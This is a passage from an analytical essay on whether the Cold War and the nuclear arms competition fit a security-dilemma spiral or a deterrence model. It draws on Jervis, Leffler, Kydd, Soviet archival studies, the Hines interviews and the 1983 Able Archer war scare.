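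Officials who try to see a conflict as their adversary does can still miss part of the adversary's view. In 1980 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown argued that American nuclear strategy should threaten what Soviet leaders valued, including the sources of their political power. Some strategists concluded that the United States should target the Communist Party and the internal security forces. Jervis agreed with Brown that the Soviet view was what mattered, but thought this reasoning left out part of it. If Soviet leaders believed their own claims that the people supported them, they might expect the party to recover after a war. Jervis pointed out that American leaders did not think destroying their own state apparatus would end democracy for good.

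In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) considers perspective-taking necessary for competition with China but warns that it can make a conflict worse. She finds that American observers tend to project their own outlook onto China, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. These biases probably need different remedies. Abbe recommends training officials to think more flexibly.

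### From the public to the people in charge

Ordinary citizens don't decide whether to deploy missiles, so experiments on the public may be a poor guide to how governments behave. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one from political elites and one from the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. But *Replication data for public and expert preferences in survey experiments* (2025) describes identical experiments on State Department employees and ordinary Americans, in which the employees were more opposed to using force against democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general.

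Findings about experienced officials may not apply to presidents, who have much more at stake and discuss their decisions with advisers. But in three large group experiments, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favor hawkish policies. One of these was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, which resembles Dulles's reaction to Soviet gestures. More diverse groups did no better. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information.

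The choice of advisers may matter more than their number. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues examined 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. Experts on China also disagree with one another, since Lin and Ralston (2026) found only weak evidence of an American consensus on the Chinese threat.

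## Did the Cold War begin in mutual fear or in Soviet expansion?

Historians began arguing about the origins of the Cold War while it was still going on, mostly without Soviet documents. According to a survey the British Association for American Studies published during glasnost, the dispute was about the motives of American and Soviet policy and how nations affect one another. Claims about Soviet motives were often speculation, but Russian archives have since released enough documents to check some of them.

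Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union was older than the Cold War. McMahon (2003), in *The origins of the Cold War in Europe, 1945–50*, describes their wartime alliance as a marriage of convenience. Little held it together except the need to defeat Germany. The United States had been hostile to the Soviet state since the revolution of 1917, and Soviet leaders saw it as the ringleader of the capitalist powers that had tried to destroy their government soon after it took power.

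### Three readings

In the orthodox reading, ideology drove the Soviet Union to expand, and the United States would have accepted reasonable settlements if Moscow had. John Lewis Gaddis gave a version of this in *We Now Know* (1997), after the first Soviet documents appeared. His 1972 book had put more weight on quarrels within American politics, but in 1997 he concluded that some kind of cold war was unavoidable while Stalin ruled. His best evidence is that Western European governments asked for American protection, while Moscow had to hold Eastern Europe by force. Critics reply that people in other parts of the world often chose differently.

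Walter LaFeber and other revisionists argue that the United States was the expansionist power. In their view, American ideology and the American economy required a world open to American business, so the Soviet Union could have had good relations with the United States only by conceding American dominance. Their best evidence is American conduct that no Soviet threat can explain. The United States worked against the British Empire even while fighting beside Britain, and it kept opposing potential rivals after the Soviet Union was gone. Jervis objects to the stronger revisionist claim that American leaders invented their fears or used them as an excuse. If that were true, Canadian and Western European leaders should have viewed Soviet behavior more calmly, and they do not appear to have done so.

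Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) comes closest to a security-dilemma reading. Leffler argues that before the Korean War, American officials sincerely feared that hunger and unemployment would let Communists take power in Western Europe through elections, subversion and unrest, but did not expect the Red Army to march west. The best evidence is that American alarm rose and fell with conditions in Western Europe at least as much as with Soviet actions. Washington responded by rebuilding western Germany and Japan, the two countries Stalin feared most. Marc Trachtenberg has objected that Leffler understates the Soviet threat.

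### Iran and Turkey

The Soviet Union and Britain had occupied Iran in 1941 and promised to leave within six months of the war's end. When the deadline passed in March 1946, Soviet troops were still in the north, where Moscow was backing a separatist government. The Soviet Union was also demanding bases on the Turkish Straits and land in eastern Turkey. Western governments saw the occupation and these demands as a single push toward the Mediterranean and Middle Eastern oil. Soviet troops left Iran that May, after protests at the United Nations and an Iranian promise of an oil concession. Moscow stopped pressing Turkey later in the year, after the United States had sent warships.

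In April 1946 the new American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, asked Stalin why he was so worried about aggression. According to *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat*, a study based on Stalin's personal archive, Stalin blamed "Churchill and his friends" and recalled the foreign intervention of 1918. He also told Smith that Germany and Japan would rise again, whatever terms the Allies imposed, and that he did not want to be caught off guard.

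In private, Stalin sounded less worried. In September 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, a close lieutenant, told the Bulgarian Communist leader Georgi Dimitrov that Stalin thought a new war in the near future was out of the question and regarded Western talk of one as blackmail. Dimitrov recorded this in his diary a month after Moscow had renewed its demands on Turkey. His entry is better evidence than the talk with Smith, because Zhdanov had less reason to make Stalin seem frightened. It counts against the idea that Stalin pressed Turkey because he feared an early attack. He may still have wanted better borders for security in a later war, since he had guessed in 1945 that war could be avoided for ten to fifteen years.

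Jervis accepts that Stalin may have wanted only oil in Iran, as the Western powers did, and that old Tsarist borders and ordinary security concerns may explain the Soviet claims on Turkey. He adds that success in either country would probably have led to further Soviet gains, and that Stalin could hardly have missed this. The Soviet retreats fit the deterrence model, but a weak state seeking security would probably have retreated too.

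### Eastern Europe, the Marshall Plan and Berlin

At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin promised free elections in Poland. When he did not allow them, many Western officials concluded that he would keep no agreement and would not stop at Poland. Roosevelt had hoped that the countries of Eastern Europe would follow a foreign policy Moscow could accept and keep some freedom at home, roughly as Finland later did. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1945 that he could not see why Russia should not have its security and Poland its independence.

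Jervis thinks a loose Soviet sphere might have prevented much of the Cold War, but he doubts that one was possible, even if each government had been willing to settle for it. Moscow tolerated almost no dissent, most of the people concerned were deeply hostile to the Soviet Union, and outside Finland local parties were too weak to run a government that Moscow would accept without controlling it.

Soviet records show that the government at least occasionally considered how its defenses looked from outside. Stalin wanted a network of treaties among the Eastern European states, originally directed against Germany. *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat* recounts that the Kremlin decided in October 1947 that the treaties should cover aggression by anyone. In February 1948 it went back to naming only "Germany or its allies", apparently in part because the wider wording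 might provoke the West into forming a military bloc. The change conceded little, and in the same month Czechoslovak Communists seized full power in Prague, which alarmed Western governments far more than any treaty clause could have.

The Marshall Plan hardened the division of Europe. In June 1947 the United States offered aid for European recovery, mainly because its officials feared a collapse. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Paris to discuss the offer but walked out within days, and Moscow then made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away. Western governments thought this showed a wish to keep Europe poor and open to revolution. Many historians who have studied the Soviet side think the plan greatly increased Stalin's fear of the West. But Jervis points to a March 1948 speech to the Politburo in which Stalin sounded optimistic and interested in expansion.

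The blockade of West Berlin a few months later is better evidence for a spiral. Western governments saw the blockade as an attempt to drive them out of the city. In August 1948 Stalin told three Western diplomats that he was responding largely to their governments' decision in London to create a West German state, and documents from his archive support his account. The Western powers wanted that state because they thought Western Europe could not recover without German industry. Stalin saw it as the return of the German threat with American backing. He meant the blockade to stop the new state, but by the time he lifted the blockade in May 1949, the state was nearly complete and NATO had existed for a month.

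### Greece

In March 1947 Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece, where a Communist-led rebellion was fighting a government that Britain could no longer afford to support. Yugoslavia, Bulgaria and Albania were doing the most to help the rebels, but American officials assumed that Stalin was behind the rebellion. Milovan Djilas, a Yugoslav Communist who met Stalin early in 1948, remembered him saying that the uprising had to stop because Britain and the United States would never let anyone break their line of communication in the Mediterranean.

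Washington was therefore wrong about who was directing the rebellion, but the restraint that Djilas remembered is evidence of Stalin's caution, not of contentment.

### Korea

Soviet and American troops had divided Korea at the 38th parallel when Japanese rule ended in 1945. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) uses documents from the Presidential Archive in Moscow to trace how Stalin came to approve North Korea's attack. His main concern was that Japan would rearm and use Korea as a bridge to the Soviet Far East. When the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked in March 1949 for permission to invade the South, Stalin refused, though he did not object to the idea itself. He told Kim that the northern army was not strong enough, that American troops were still in the South, and that the United States would be more likely to interfere if the North broke the agreement on the parallel.

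Stalin misread the coming withdrawal of American troops from South Korea. He told his ambassador in April that its purpose was to free the South Korean army to act, and predicted a surprise attack in June. Washington had postponed the withdrawal several times because it feared that the South would collapse without American troops. The commander of the American military advisers there told the South Koreans that if they invaded the North, he would pull his men out and economic aid would stop. The Soviet ambassador had good sources in Seoul but reported Stalin's own opinion back to him.

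Up to this point events fit the spiral model, because Stalin saw the American withdrawal as preparation for an attack. But his fear made him more careful. He ordered his ambassador and Kim Il Sung to avoid provoking the South, and closed a Soviet naval base and two air force liaison offices in North Korea, partly to show the world that his intentions were peaceful. He became bolder only after the Americans had left and no attack had come. By September he was willing to consider a limited northern offensive, and at the end of January 1950 he agreed to help Kim Il Sung take the South. Kim Donggil (2011), in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn*, connects the sudden change with Stalin's negotiations with China earlier that month.

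In an interview with American RadioWorks, Weathersby lists the reasons Stalin gave when Kim Il Sung visited Moscow in April. Information from the United States suggested that the mood there was against intervening, and the Soviet atomic bomb and the new alliance with China made intervention even less likely. Stalin still worried about American intervention until the day of the attack and insisted on complete secrecy. Mao Zedong was calmer. He told Kim in May that the Americans would not start a third world war over such a small territory, according to documents that Weathersby presents in *New Russian Documents on the Korean War*.

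Stalin approved the North Korean attack expecting no American resistance. When the United States intervened, he sent his ambassador a series of agitated questions about the situation on 1 July. Western leaders who took the attack as proof of his appetite for risk had therefore misjudged him.

One document may suggest a different plan. In August 1950 Stalin, in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, explained to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, why Soviet delegates had been boycotting the United Nations Security Council when it voted to defend South Korea. He claimed that their absence had given Washington a free hand to commit "more foolishness" and that the United States was now distracted from Europe. In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Kim Donggil thinks Stalin had wanted the Americans drawn into a war with China, which would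 delay a third world war, while William Stueck thinks he was reassuring a nervous ally after the fact. Stueck's reading fits the rest of the record better, because in April Stalin had told Kim Il Sung to win quickly, and a quick victory would have left the Americans little time to become entangled.

Fear also played a part in what Stalin did next. As American troops advanced through North Korea that October, he urged Mao to send an army. "If a war is inevitable, then let it be waged now," he wrote, and not in a few years when Japan had recovered as an American ally (Wilson Center Digital Archive). After Chinese troops drove the Americans back and Washington kept the war limited to Korea, his fear subsided, but American restraint did not make him more eager for peace. In June 1951 he told Mao that a long war would teach the Chinese army modern methods and shake Truman's government.

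Jervis finds the attack on South Korea even harder to explain as a search for security than the pressure on Turkey and Iran. Weathersby believes that denying Japan a foothold was one of Stalin's reasons for taking the risk. But North Korea already gave him a buffer, and he nearly lost all of it because of the attack. He seems to have approved the attack because he expected to gain something and lose little. That would make him more like the adversary in the deterrence model than the one in the spiral model, though less willing to take risks than the deterrence model assumes.

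The attack then set off a real spiral, in which each side armed against forces that the other had built in response to Korea. The United States roughly tripled its military spending and began pressing its allies to rearm West Germany. According to an account from outside the Russian archives, Stalin told Eastern European leaders in January 1951 that NATO would complete its reorganization by the end of 1953, and that they needed fully equipped armies by then.

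### Jervis's verdict

In a 2001 article, Jervis concluded that fear and misperception made the Cold War worse in many places, but that removing them would not have ended it. Readers who knew his work on the security dilemma had expected him to find one. When Gavin first met him, he asked, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" Gavin had read the article three or four times before accepting its conclusion.

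Jervis considers Stalin's outlook and behavior enough to explain why the Cold War started, though they may not have been necessary for it. Stalin had no real colleagues and killed those he saw as rivals. His ideology held that capitalist states were bound to be hostile. In letters from the autumn of 1945, he and Molotov treated the British and Americans as enemies or rivals who understood only firmness. Jervis cannot think of anything that would have made Stalin feel secure, short of the United States withdrawing its power from Western Europe and much of the continent deferring to Moscow as Finland did. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his dictatorship and keep Soviet citizens away from Western visitors and ideas, so an easing of international tension would have threatened his rule at home.

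Stalin's successors also found the status quo unacceptable. They believed that history was moving toward Communism and that they had a duty to help it along. Khrushchev told President John F. Kennedy at Vienna in 1961 that the Soviet Union would not impose Communism on anyone, but that Communism would triumph anyway. He also said that conflict was inevitable if the United States tried to confine Communism to the countries that already had it. In 1967 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko complained in a Politburo memorandum that American policy was to preserve the global status quo. An American promise to respect existing arrangements would therefore have settled little. Soviet leaders would not risk what they had in order to gain more, but they expected more and took opportunities to get it.

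The United States had most of what it wanted in 1945 and would gladly have kept the world as it was. Its officials did not believe this was possible, so they tried to weaken the Soviet Union. In Jervis's words, "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains." Their first formal statement of Cold War aims, in 1948, called for reducing Soviet power and influence until it no longer threatened the peace, and for a basic change in how Moscow conducted its foreign relations. They pursued these aims through covert action and psychological warfare, which a Soviet official could not have distinguished from expansion.

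Jervis calls the root of the conflict "at best" a clash of social systems. George Kennan had written that Westerners came to hate Soviet leaders for what they did, while Communists hated Western governments for what they were. Jervis thinks this is too easy on the West, since many Americans also doubted that a free economy could survive in a largely socialist world. He describes the result as a deep security dilemma. That term fits the American side of his account better than the Soviet side, because he also says the Soviets did not seek mutual security if it meant keeping the status quo.

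By the early 1950s, the outlines of a European settlement that both sides could tolerate already existed, but they took almost a quarter of a century to sign it. Jervis thinks that if each side had understood what the other feared, they might have signed it sooner and had a shorter Cold War with less strife.

The historian Sergey Radchenko disputes the emphasis on social systems. In four case studies, he finds that concern for prestige and credibility drove policy, rather than class struggle or rival visions of the modern world. If he is right, Jervis may have taken Soviet ideological language too literally, and Khrushchev at Vienna may have been demanding respect as much as room for revolution. But that respect might have included accepting a superpower's right to expand, so Moscow would not necessarily have been easier to satisfy.

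### Kydd's reading

Andrew Kydd reached a similar conclusion by a different method in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He models how suspicion grows in a chapter called *The Spiral of Fear*, then applies the model to the years 1945 to 1950. Kydd thinks the traditional account of Soviet expansion is closer to the truth than a tragic spiral between two powers that wanted only security. In his reading, the United States wanted security and was fairly trusting at first, while the Soviet Union was suspicious from the beginning and probably had wider aims. American trust then declined, with good reason, because of Soviet behavior.

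Kydd uses history to illustrate his model rather than to test it, because the model can produce almost any pattern of events under suitable assumptions about beliefs. One difficulty is that much of the evidence about Soviet aims comes from how Moscow treated weak neighbors. Soviet pressure on Iran is evidence of ambition, but weaker evidence of how Stalin would have behaved toward a country with atomic bombs. Another is that stronger states in the model are more likely to exploit others, and the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union in 1945, so a Soviet official who reasoned as Kydd's states do would also have had grounds for suspicion.

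### Was reassurance ever tried?

Jervis's verdict depends on how Stalin would have responded to reassurance, a policy that the Truman administration did not pursue for long. Stalin had taken Hiroshima as an attempt to intimidate him, but Henry Stimson's proposal to approach Moscow directly about the atomic bomb came to nothing. Under the plan it presented to the United Nations in 1946, the United States would have kept its bombs until international controls were working. Truman dismissed Henry Wallace, the one Cabinet member who argued for reassurance. Because the administration never made a serious offer, it could not know that one would have failed.

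Stalin also gave some signs of interest in cooperation. He told Ambassador Smith in 1946 that Soviet-American disagreements could be settled "if mutual desire exists". In April 1947 he told Harold Stassen, a prominent American Republican, that the two systems could cooperate if both wanted to, and then had the conversation published in *Pravda* and as a pamphlet. *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat* treats this as a possible signal to the West, and concludes that Stalin left some room for compromise until both sides began forming blocs later that year. But Stalin gave up nothing by making such statements, and it is unclear what he meant by cooperation.

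Jervis concedes that the United States could have done more to calm Soviet fears of its nuclear monopoly. But he doubts that any reasonable effort would have persuaded Stalin to do without a bomb of his own, since even a disarmed United States would still have known how to build one. Roosevelt had also tried some reassurance, sending Stalin vast wartime aid and largely accepting a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. The hostile letters to Molotov came after several years of this, but also after Hiroshima and the abrupt end of the aid, so they don't clearly show that reassurance failed.

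The American armed forces shrank from about twelve million people in 1945 to about one and a half million in 1947, but this was not a deliberate gesture of reassurance. Stalin could explain peaceful behavior without assuming good intentions. When a visitor asked him in January 1946 about a proposal to bring American troops home and train them for war with the Soviet Union, he answered that no victorious power could fight a former ally, because its soldiers were sick of war. Dulles later explained Soviet troop cuts in much the same way. When American troops left Korea, Stalin first suspected a plot and then saw an opportunity. That withdrawal was not meant to reassure him either, but his reaction suggests that he might also have misread a deliberate gesture.

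Washington did not fully test firmness either. Vojtech Mastny, a historian of Stalin's foreign policy, has considered whether a tougher Western position might have led to a better outcome. Korea is the most plausible case where it might have. Fear of the Americans had held Stalin back in March 1949, and he approved the attack on South Korea a year later largely because he thought they would stay out. A clear American commitment to South Korea in early 1950 might have prevented the war and much of the rearmament that followed.

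Historians cannot settle from the archives what would have happened under either policy, because governments record how they answered the offers they received but seldom how they would have answered others. Jervis notes that the available Soviet documents show no willingness to reciprocate initiatives the Americans might have taken, but this is weak evidence that Stalin was beyond reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records would show no such willingness for 90 percent of leaders who could not be reassured, and for 80 percent of those who could, because nobody had made them an offer. A historian who began with even odds and found no sign of willingness should then put the chance that Stalin was beyond reassurance at only 53 percent.

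The record of what Stalin said is also incomplete. Much of his personal archive is still closed, and in the mid-1990s Weathersby could not get the records of Stalin's April 1950 meetings with Kim Il Sung. Many of the surviving statements were meant to persuade someone, as the letter to Gottwald was. Even a full archive might not show whether Stalin could have been reassured, because he could have changed his mind when faced with a real proposal, or accepted one to gain time. There is good evidence that he would have been very hard to reassure, but the claim that nobody could have done it rests on a judgment of his character.

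## Was the nuclear arms competition a spiral?

Stalin's outlook may be enough to explain how the Cold War began, but both sides kept adding to their nuclear forces for more than thirty years after he died in 1953. Rivals can have a real political quarrel and still buy weapons that neither would want if it could trust the other to stop buying them. The quarrel still matters, because a government fears another state's weapons only when it distrusts that state. Jervis notes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that arms control specialists never worried that British forces were vulnerable to an American or French attack.

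If the arms competition was a spiral, each side was responding to the other's weapons, mainly out of fear, and became less safe by doing so. Under the deterrence model, Soviet leaders were building weapons to gain leverage over the West, and American restraint gave them an opportunity.

According to Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence and the Cold War* (1995), the United States had about 3,500 nuclear warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300. By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had enough intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to destroy about half of the American population and industry. In the 1970s the two forces were roughly equal, and both countries were fitting their missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

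### Fear of falling behind

In 2001 Jervis judged that the arms competition may have been a security dilemma, at least after the Soviet Union gained a second-strike capability in the mid-1960s. Each side tended to believe that the other wanted superiority for political leverage. He found that "nightmares of inferiority" drove leaders on both sides instead, and that the details of the nuclear balance did not influence them during crises. Some American commanders did want superiority to coerce the Soviet Union. Most civilians who favored it wanted insurance in case of war, stronger deterrence or an answer to critics at home.

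Only one side could have superiority, and it could frighten the other even when the motive for it was defensive. Jervis therefore describes the pursuit of superiority as a deep security dilemma. Mutual security became possible only when leaders on both sides gave up hope of superiority in exchange for arrangements that also denied it to their rival.

Jervis thinks the case for a security dilemma is even stronger for conventional forces in Europe, where the size and offensive posture of the Soviet army alarmed Western governments. The United States responded with larger strategic forces and a wider range of options for using nuclear weapons if the Soviet army attacked. These threatened the Soviet Union itself, so the Soviet forces in Europe had made their own country less secure.

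### Did each side respond to the other's weapons?

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the best-known version of the action-reaction claim in a speech in September 1967. He said that a nuclear buildup by either side, or even the realistic possibility of one, would trigger a response from the other, whatever they intended. As an example, he said that his own department had not known in 1961 how many missiles Moscow would build, so it prepared for a large Soviet force and ended up with more missiles than it needed.

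Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) cite this remark in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a defense of American nuclear programs. (David Trachtenberg is a former defense official, not the historian Marc Trachtenberg.) They accept that the two sides influenced each other but deny that the United States led the process. They also find no evidence that American restraint produced Soviet restraint.

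Brown's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a country that is behind may keep building while its rival cuts. For example, a country in Richardson's equations might have a reaction of 1, a fatigue of 1 and no grievance. If it starts with no arms and its rival holds steady at 10, it has 6.3 after one year. If the rival then cuts to 9, the country keeps building toward 9. An official on the rival's side could truthfully say that the country built while the rival cut, even though the buildup was entirely a reaction to the rival's arms.

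This explanation works only while the country is behind. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs around 1970 and kept adding to them, but it still had fewer strategic warheads in total. Whether it was still catching up therefore depends on whether Soviet planners were counting ICBMs or warheads.

Soviet spending also grew less steadily than Brown implied. Marc Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* discusses the view that this growth had been capped before Gorbachev took office. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since about 1976, so they may already have leveled off when Brown spoke. These purchases did not rise sharply when American spending did in the early 1980s, which is also a problem for a simple action-reaction account.

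### Wohlstetter's forecasts

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested a common explanation of the arms race, that the Pentagon regularly overestimated future Soviet forces and then built too much in response. In two articles for *Foreign Policy*, he compared American defense secretaries' predictions from the 1960s and early 1970s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the 51 forecasts he examined gave a range for the number of missiles or bombers. The low end never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and the high end reached it only nine times.

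Wohlstetter also found that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than half since the early 1960s. If the Pentagon was underestimating the Soviet Union and spending less, exaggerated forecasts can't have been driving an ever larger American effort. He concluded that the two countries were rivals but not in a race. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he thought the public had some reason to use it, since each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programs.

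Michael Nacht and other critics replied in the same journal. One problem with Wohlstetter's argument is the period he chose. In the late 1950s, American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, but in 1962 it had only about 20 ICBM warheads. The American buildup that began in 1961 owed much to that fear, and the later Soviet buildup was partly an attempt to catch up.

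Counting missiles and bombers also leaves out their quality. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967 but went on to give many of them multiple warheads, partly to overwhelm a nationwide Soviet missile defense that Moscow never built. Many of the 51 forecasts also predicted the same Soviet buildup in successive years and probably contained the same mistake, so they are not independent tests.

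Later forecasts were too high. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 warheads on ICBMs, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but it had fewer than half that number. Wohlstetter therefore refuted the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces, but not the broader claim that fear of future Soviet forces influenced what the United States built.

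According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American intelligence officers also overlooked how much American policies, including responses to the Soviet threat, would influence that threat, partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. The spiral model predicts this kind of error, but analysts could have made it whether or not the Soviet Union was expansionist.

### What statistics can show

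If the competition worked as Richardson's equations describe, increases in one country's arms should help predict later increases in the other's. In *The War Ledger* (1980), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found little sign of this. Each superpower's own past effort predicted its spending on strategic weapons better than its rival's effort did. This suggests that budgets grew mainly from habit or domestic pressure.

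Other researchers did find a reaction when they assumed that governments could look ahead. John Williams and Michael McGinnis pointed out in 1988 that a government with good intelligence would respond to what it expected its rival to do, without waiting a year. The two countries' spending would then change at about the same time, and a test for delayed responses alone would miss the connection. They found evidence consistent with this. Charles Ostrom and Robin Marra found in 1986 that American defense budgets responded to estimates of Soviet spending, but also to public opinion and the budget deficit.

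Correlations between the two sides' military budgets are a poor guide to whether each was reacting to the other. If two defense ministries each raise spending by 4 percent a year out of habit, their budgets will be almost perfectly correlated although neither reacts to the other. Budgets can also show no correlation when two countries react strongly to each other but have settled at a stable level of spending. The Soviet figures are also unreliable. Moscow kept its real military budget secret, so the CIA estimated what Soviet forces would cost, and in 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy they consumed.

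Four historians who wrote the Pentagon's official history of the competition up to 1972 examined the sequence of decisions instead. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote the historians' conclusion that neither side had developed its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, which counts against a mechanical spiral. But the historians also rejected explanations based on "inexorable Soviet designs" and found that the two sides had influenced each other in complex ways.

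### What Soviet officials said afterward

In 1990, John Hines, a former US Army officer and specialist on the Soviet military, began asking Soviet officials in Moscow why they had wanted nuclear weapons, which budgets and warhead counts do not reveal. The interviews became the basis of *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon by Hines and two colleagues at the contractor BDM. It includes interviews with 21 people from the Soviet side and seven former American officials. The Soviet interviewees included generals from the General Staff and the missile forces, military analysts, missile designers and Communist Party officials who had overseen the arms industry.

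In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, Hines (1995) explains that he tried to keep the answers honest by asking everyone the same questions where he could, interviewing people separately, and avoiding any mention of what others had said. Many interviewees were suspicious of him, and he sometimes needed several meetings over three or four years to get useful answers.

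Nearly all of them said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. They pointed to accurate American warheads that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, the American refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and new missiles in Europe in the 1980s that could reach Soviet command posts with little warning. The German surprise attack of June 1941 still influenced all their planning.

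Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos were relatively poorly protected and stood close together near their control centers. Soviet commanders reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

Their fear had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, point out that the American war plan always included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. Soviet planners kept a similar option for much of the period. Each side saw its own option as defensive, but the other could easily mistake it for a plan to start a war.

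The Soviet officials also said that their government had sought superiority. They thought new technology could upset an equal balance at any time, so the balance would be stable only if one side was clearly ahead, and they wanted to be that side. The better-informed officers did not expect to win a nuclear war. A 1968 Defense Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union could not win one even if it struck first. They wanted superiority for security, which Hines takes to include the security of Soviet influence in Europe and around the world. A government that defines its security so broadly is hard to classify as a security seeker. The Soviet Union had gained some advantage by the early 1980s, but its leaders did not feel safer.

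Fear of the United States explained the kinds of weapons the Soviet Union built better than it explained their number. Soviet designers copied American advances, such as multiple warheads. They also built a space shuttle because they wrongly believed the American one was a military system. The number of weapons depended more on the Soviet arms industry, which wanted steady production. At one point the country had 12 ICBMs in development. When some officials proposed building fewer missiles, industry representatives objected that this would cause unemployment. After Dmitri Ustinov, the most powerful of the arms industrialists, became defense minister in 1976, General Makhmut Gareev said the military had "been taken over by the enemy".

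If this is right, part of the competition was a spiral in which only one side was reacting. American analysts took the number and variety of Soviet missiles as evidence of aggressive plans, when many were built to keep factories busy. American restraint could have slowed the development of new technology but might have done little to reduce the number of Soviet missiles. That would help explain Brown's complaint without assuming, as the deterrence model does, that Moscow was taking advantage of weakness.

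Retired officials may forget, defend themselves or blame others, and the generals had an obvious reason to blame industry. Hines reports that industrialists also said they usually won such disputes, but Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that industry had decided the size of Soviet forces. Brezhnev, Andropov and Ustinov, who had made the largest decisions, died before the interviews began.

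### The war scare of 1983

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered them to look for signs of a surprise attack, in a program the KGB called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers in Western capitals had to watch for lights left on late in defense ministries, unusual movements by senior officials and changes at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues doubted an attack was coming. They still reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them.

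US-Soviet relations were very bad by the autumn of 1983. Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March, Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. In early November NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 version included new message formats and periods of radio silence.

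During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. They also stopped most routine military flights, probably to keep more planes ready for combat. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the alert level of American forces. Soviet commanders might have taken a higher alert as confirmation of their fears.

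American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The agencies interpreted much of the public Soviet talk of war as an effort to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret reports, criticized those estimates as overconfident. It thought some Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without knowing it.

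The board's report also described a KGB computer program that rated Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. Soviet experts thought their country would be safe at 60, but by 1984 the program rated the Soviet Union at 45, close to the danger level of 40. If Soviet leaders took the program seriously, their country's economic decline would have made them more afraid of an American attack, whatever the United States did.

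Some historians doubt that there was a war scare. Simon Miles, who used records from former Soviet allies, argued in 2020 that the KGB was still setting RYAN up in 1983, that Soviet intelligence recognized Able Archer as an exercise, and that the leadership did not expect an attack. Gordon Barrass, a former British official, also doubts that Moscow feared an imminent strike. One of Hines's main witnesses, General Andrian Danilevich, remembered 1983 as very tense but denied that there had been a war scare in the General Staff.

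The board relied mainly on intelligence reports and Soviet military activity, and Miles on the files of allied governments. Neither had the full records of the Soviet leadership. An alert is weak evidence that Soviet leaders expected war, because a cautious commander might order one whenever a rival practiced using nuclear weapons. RYAN's secrecy counts against the idea that Soviet fear was only propaganda, since a secret program could not influence Western voters. But a nuclear power may want a warning system even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

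If the board was right, Able Archer fits the spiral model closely. NATO practiced a procedure it regarded as defensive, some Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for an attack, and American analysts dismissed their alarm. If Miles is right, the exercise was not a narrow escape, but the suspicion that led Andropov to start RYAN in 1981 still needs explaining. The 1984 estimates point toward the deterrence model, since concessions would encourage leaders who were only pretending to be afraid in order to stop a missile deployment.

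### Provocation and restraint

Lebow and Stein distinguish the strategy of deterrence from its reality. The strategy consisted of the buildups, deployments and threats that leaders used to influence their rivals. The reality was that a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides. They argue that the strategy often provoked the behavior it was meant to prevent, while the reality made leaders more careful.

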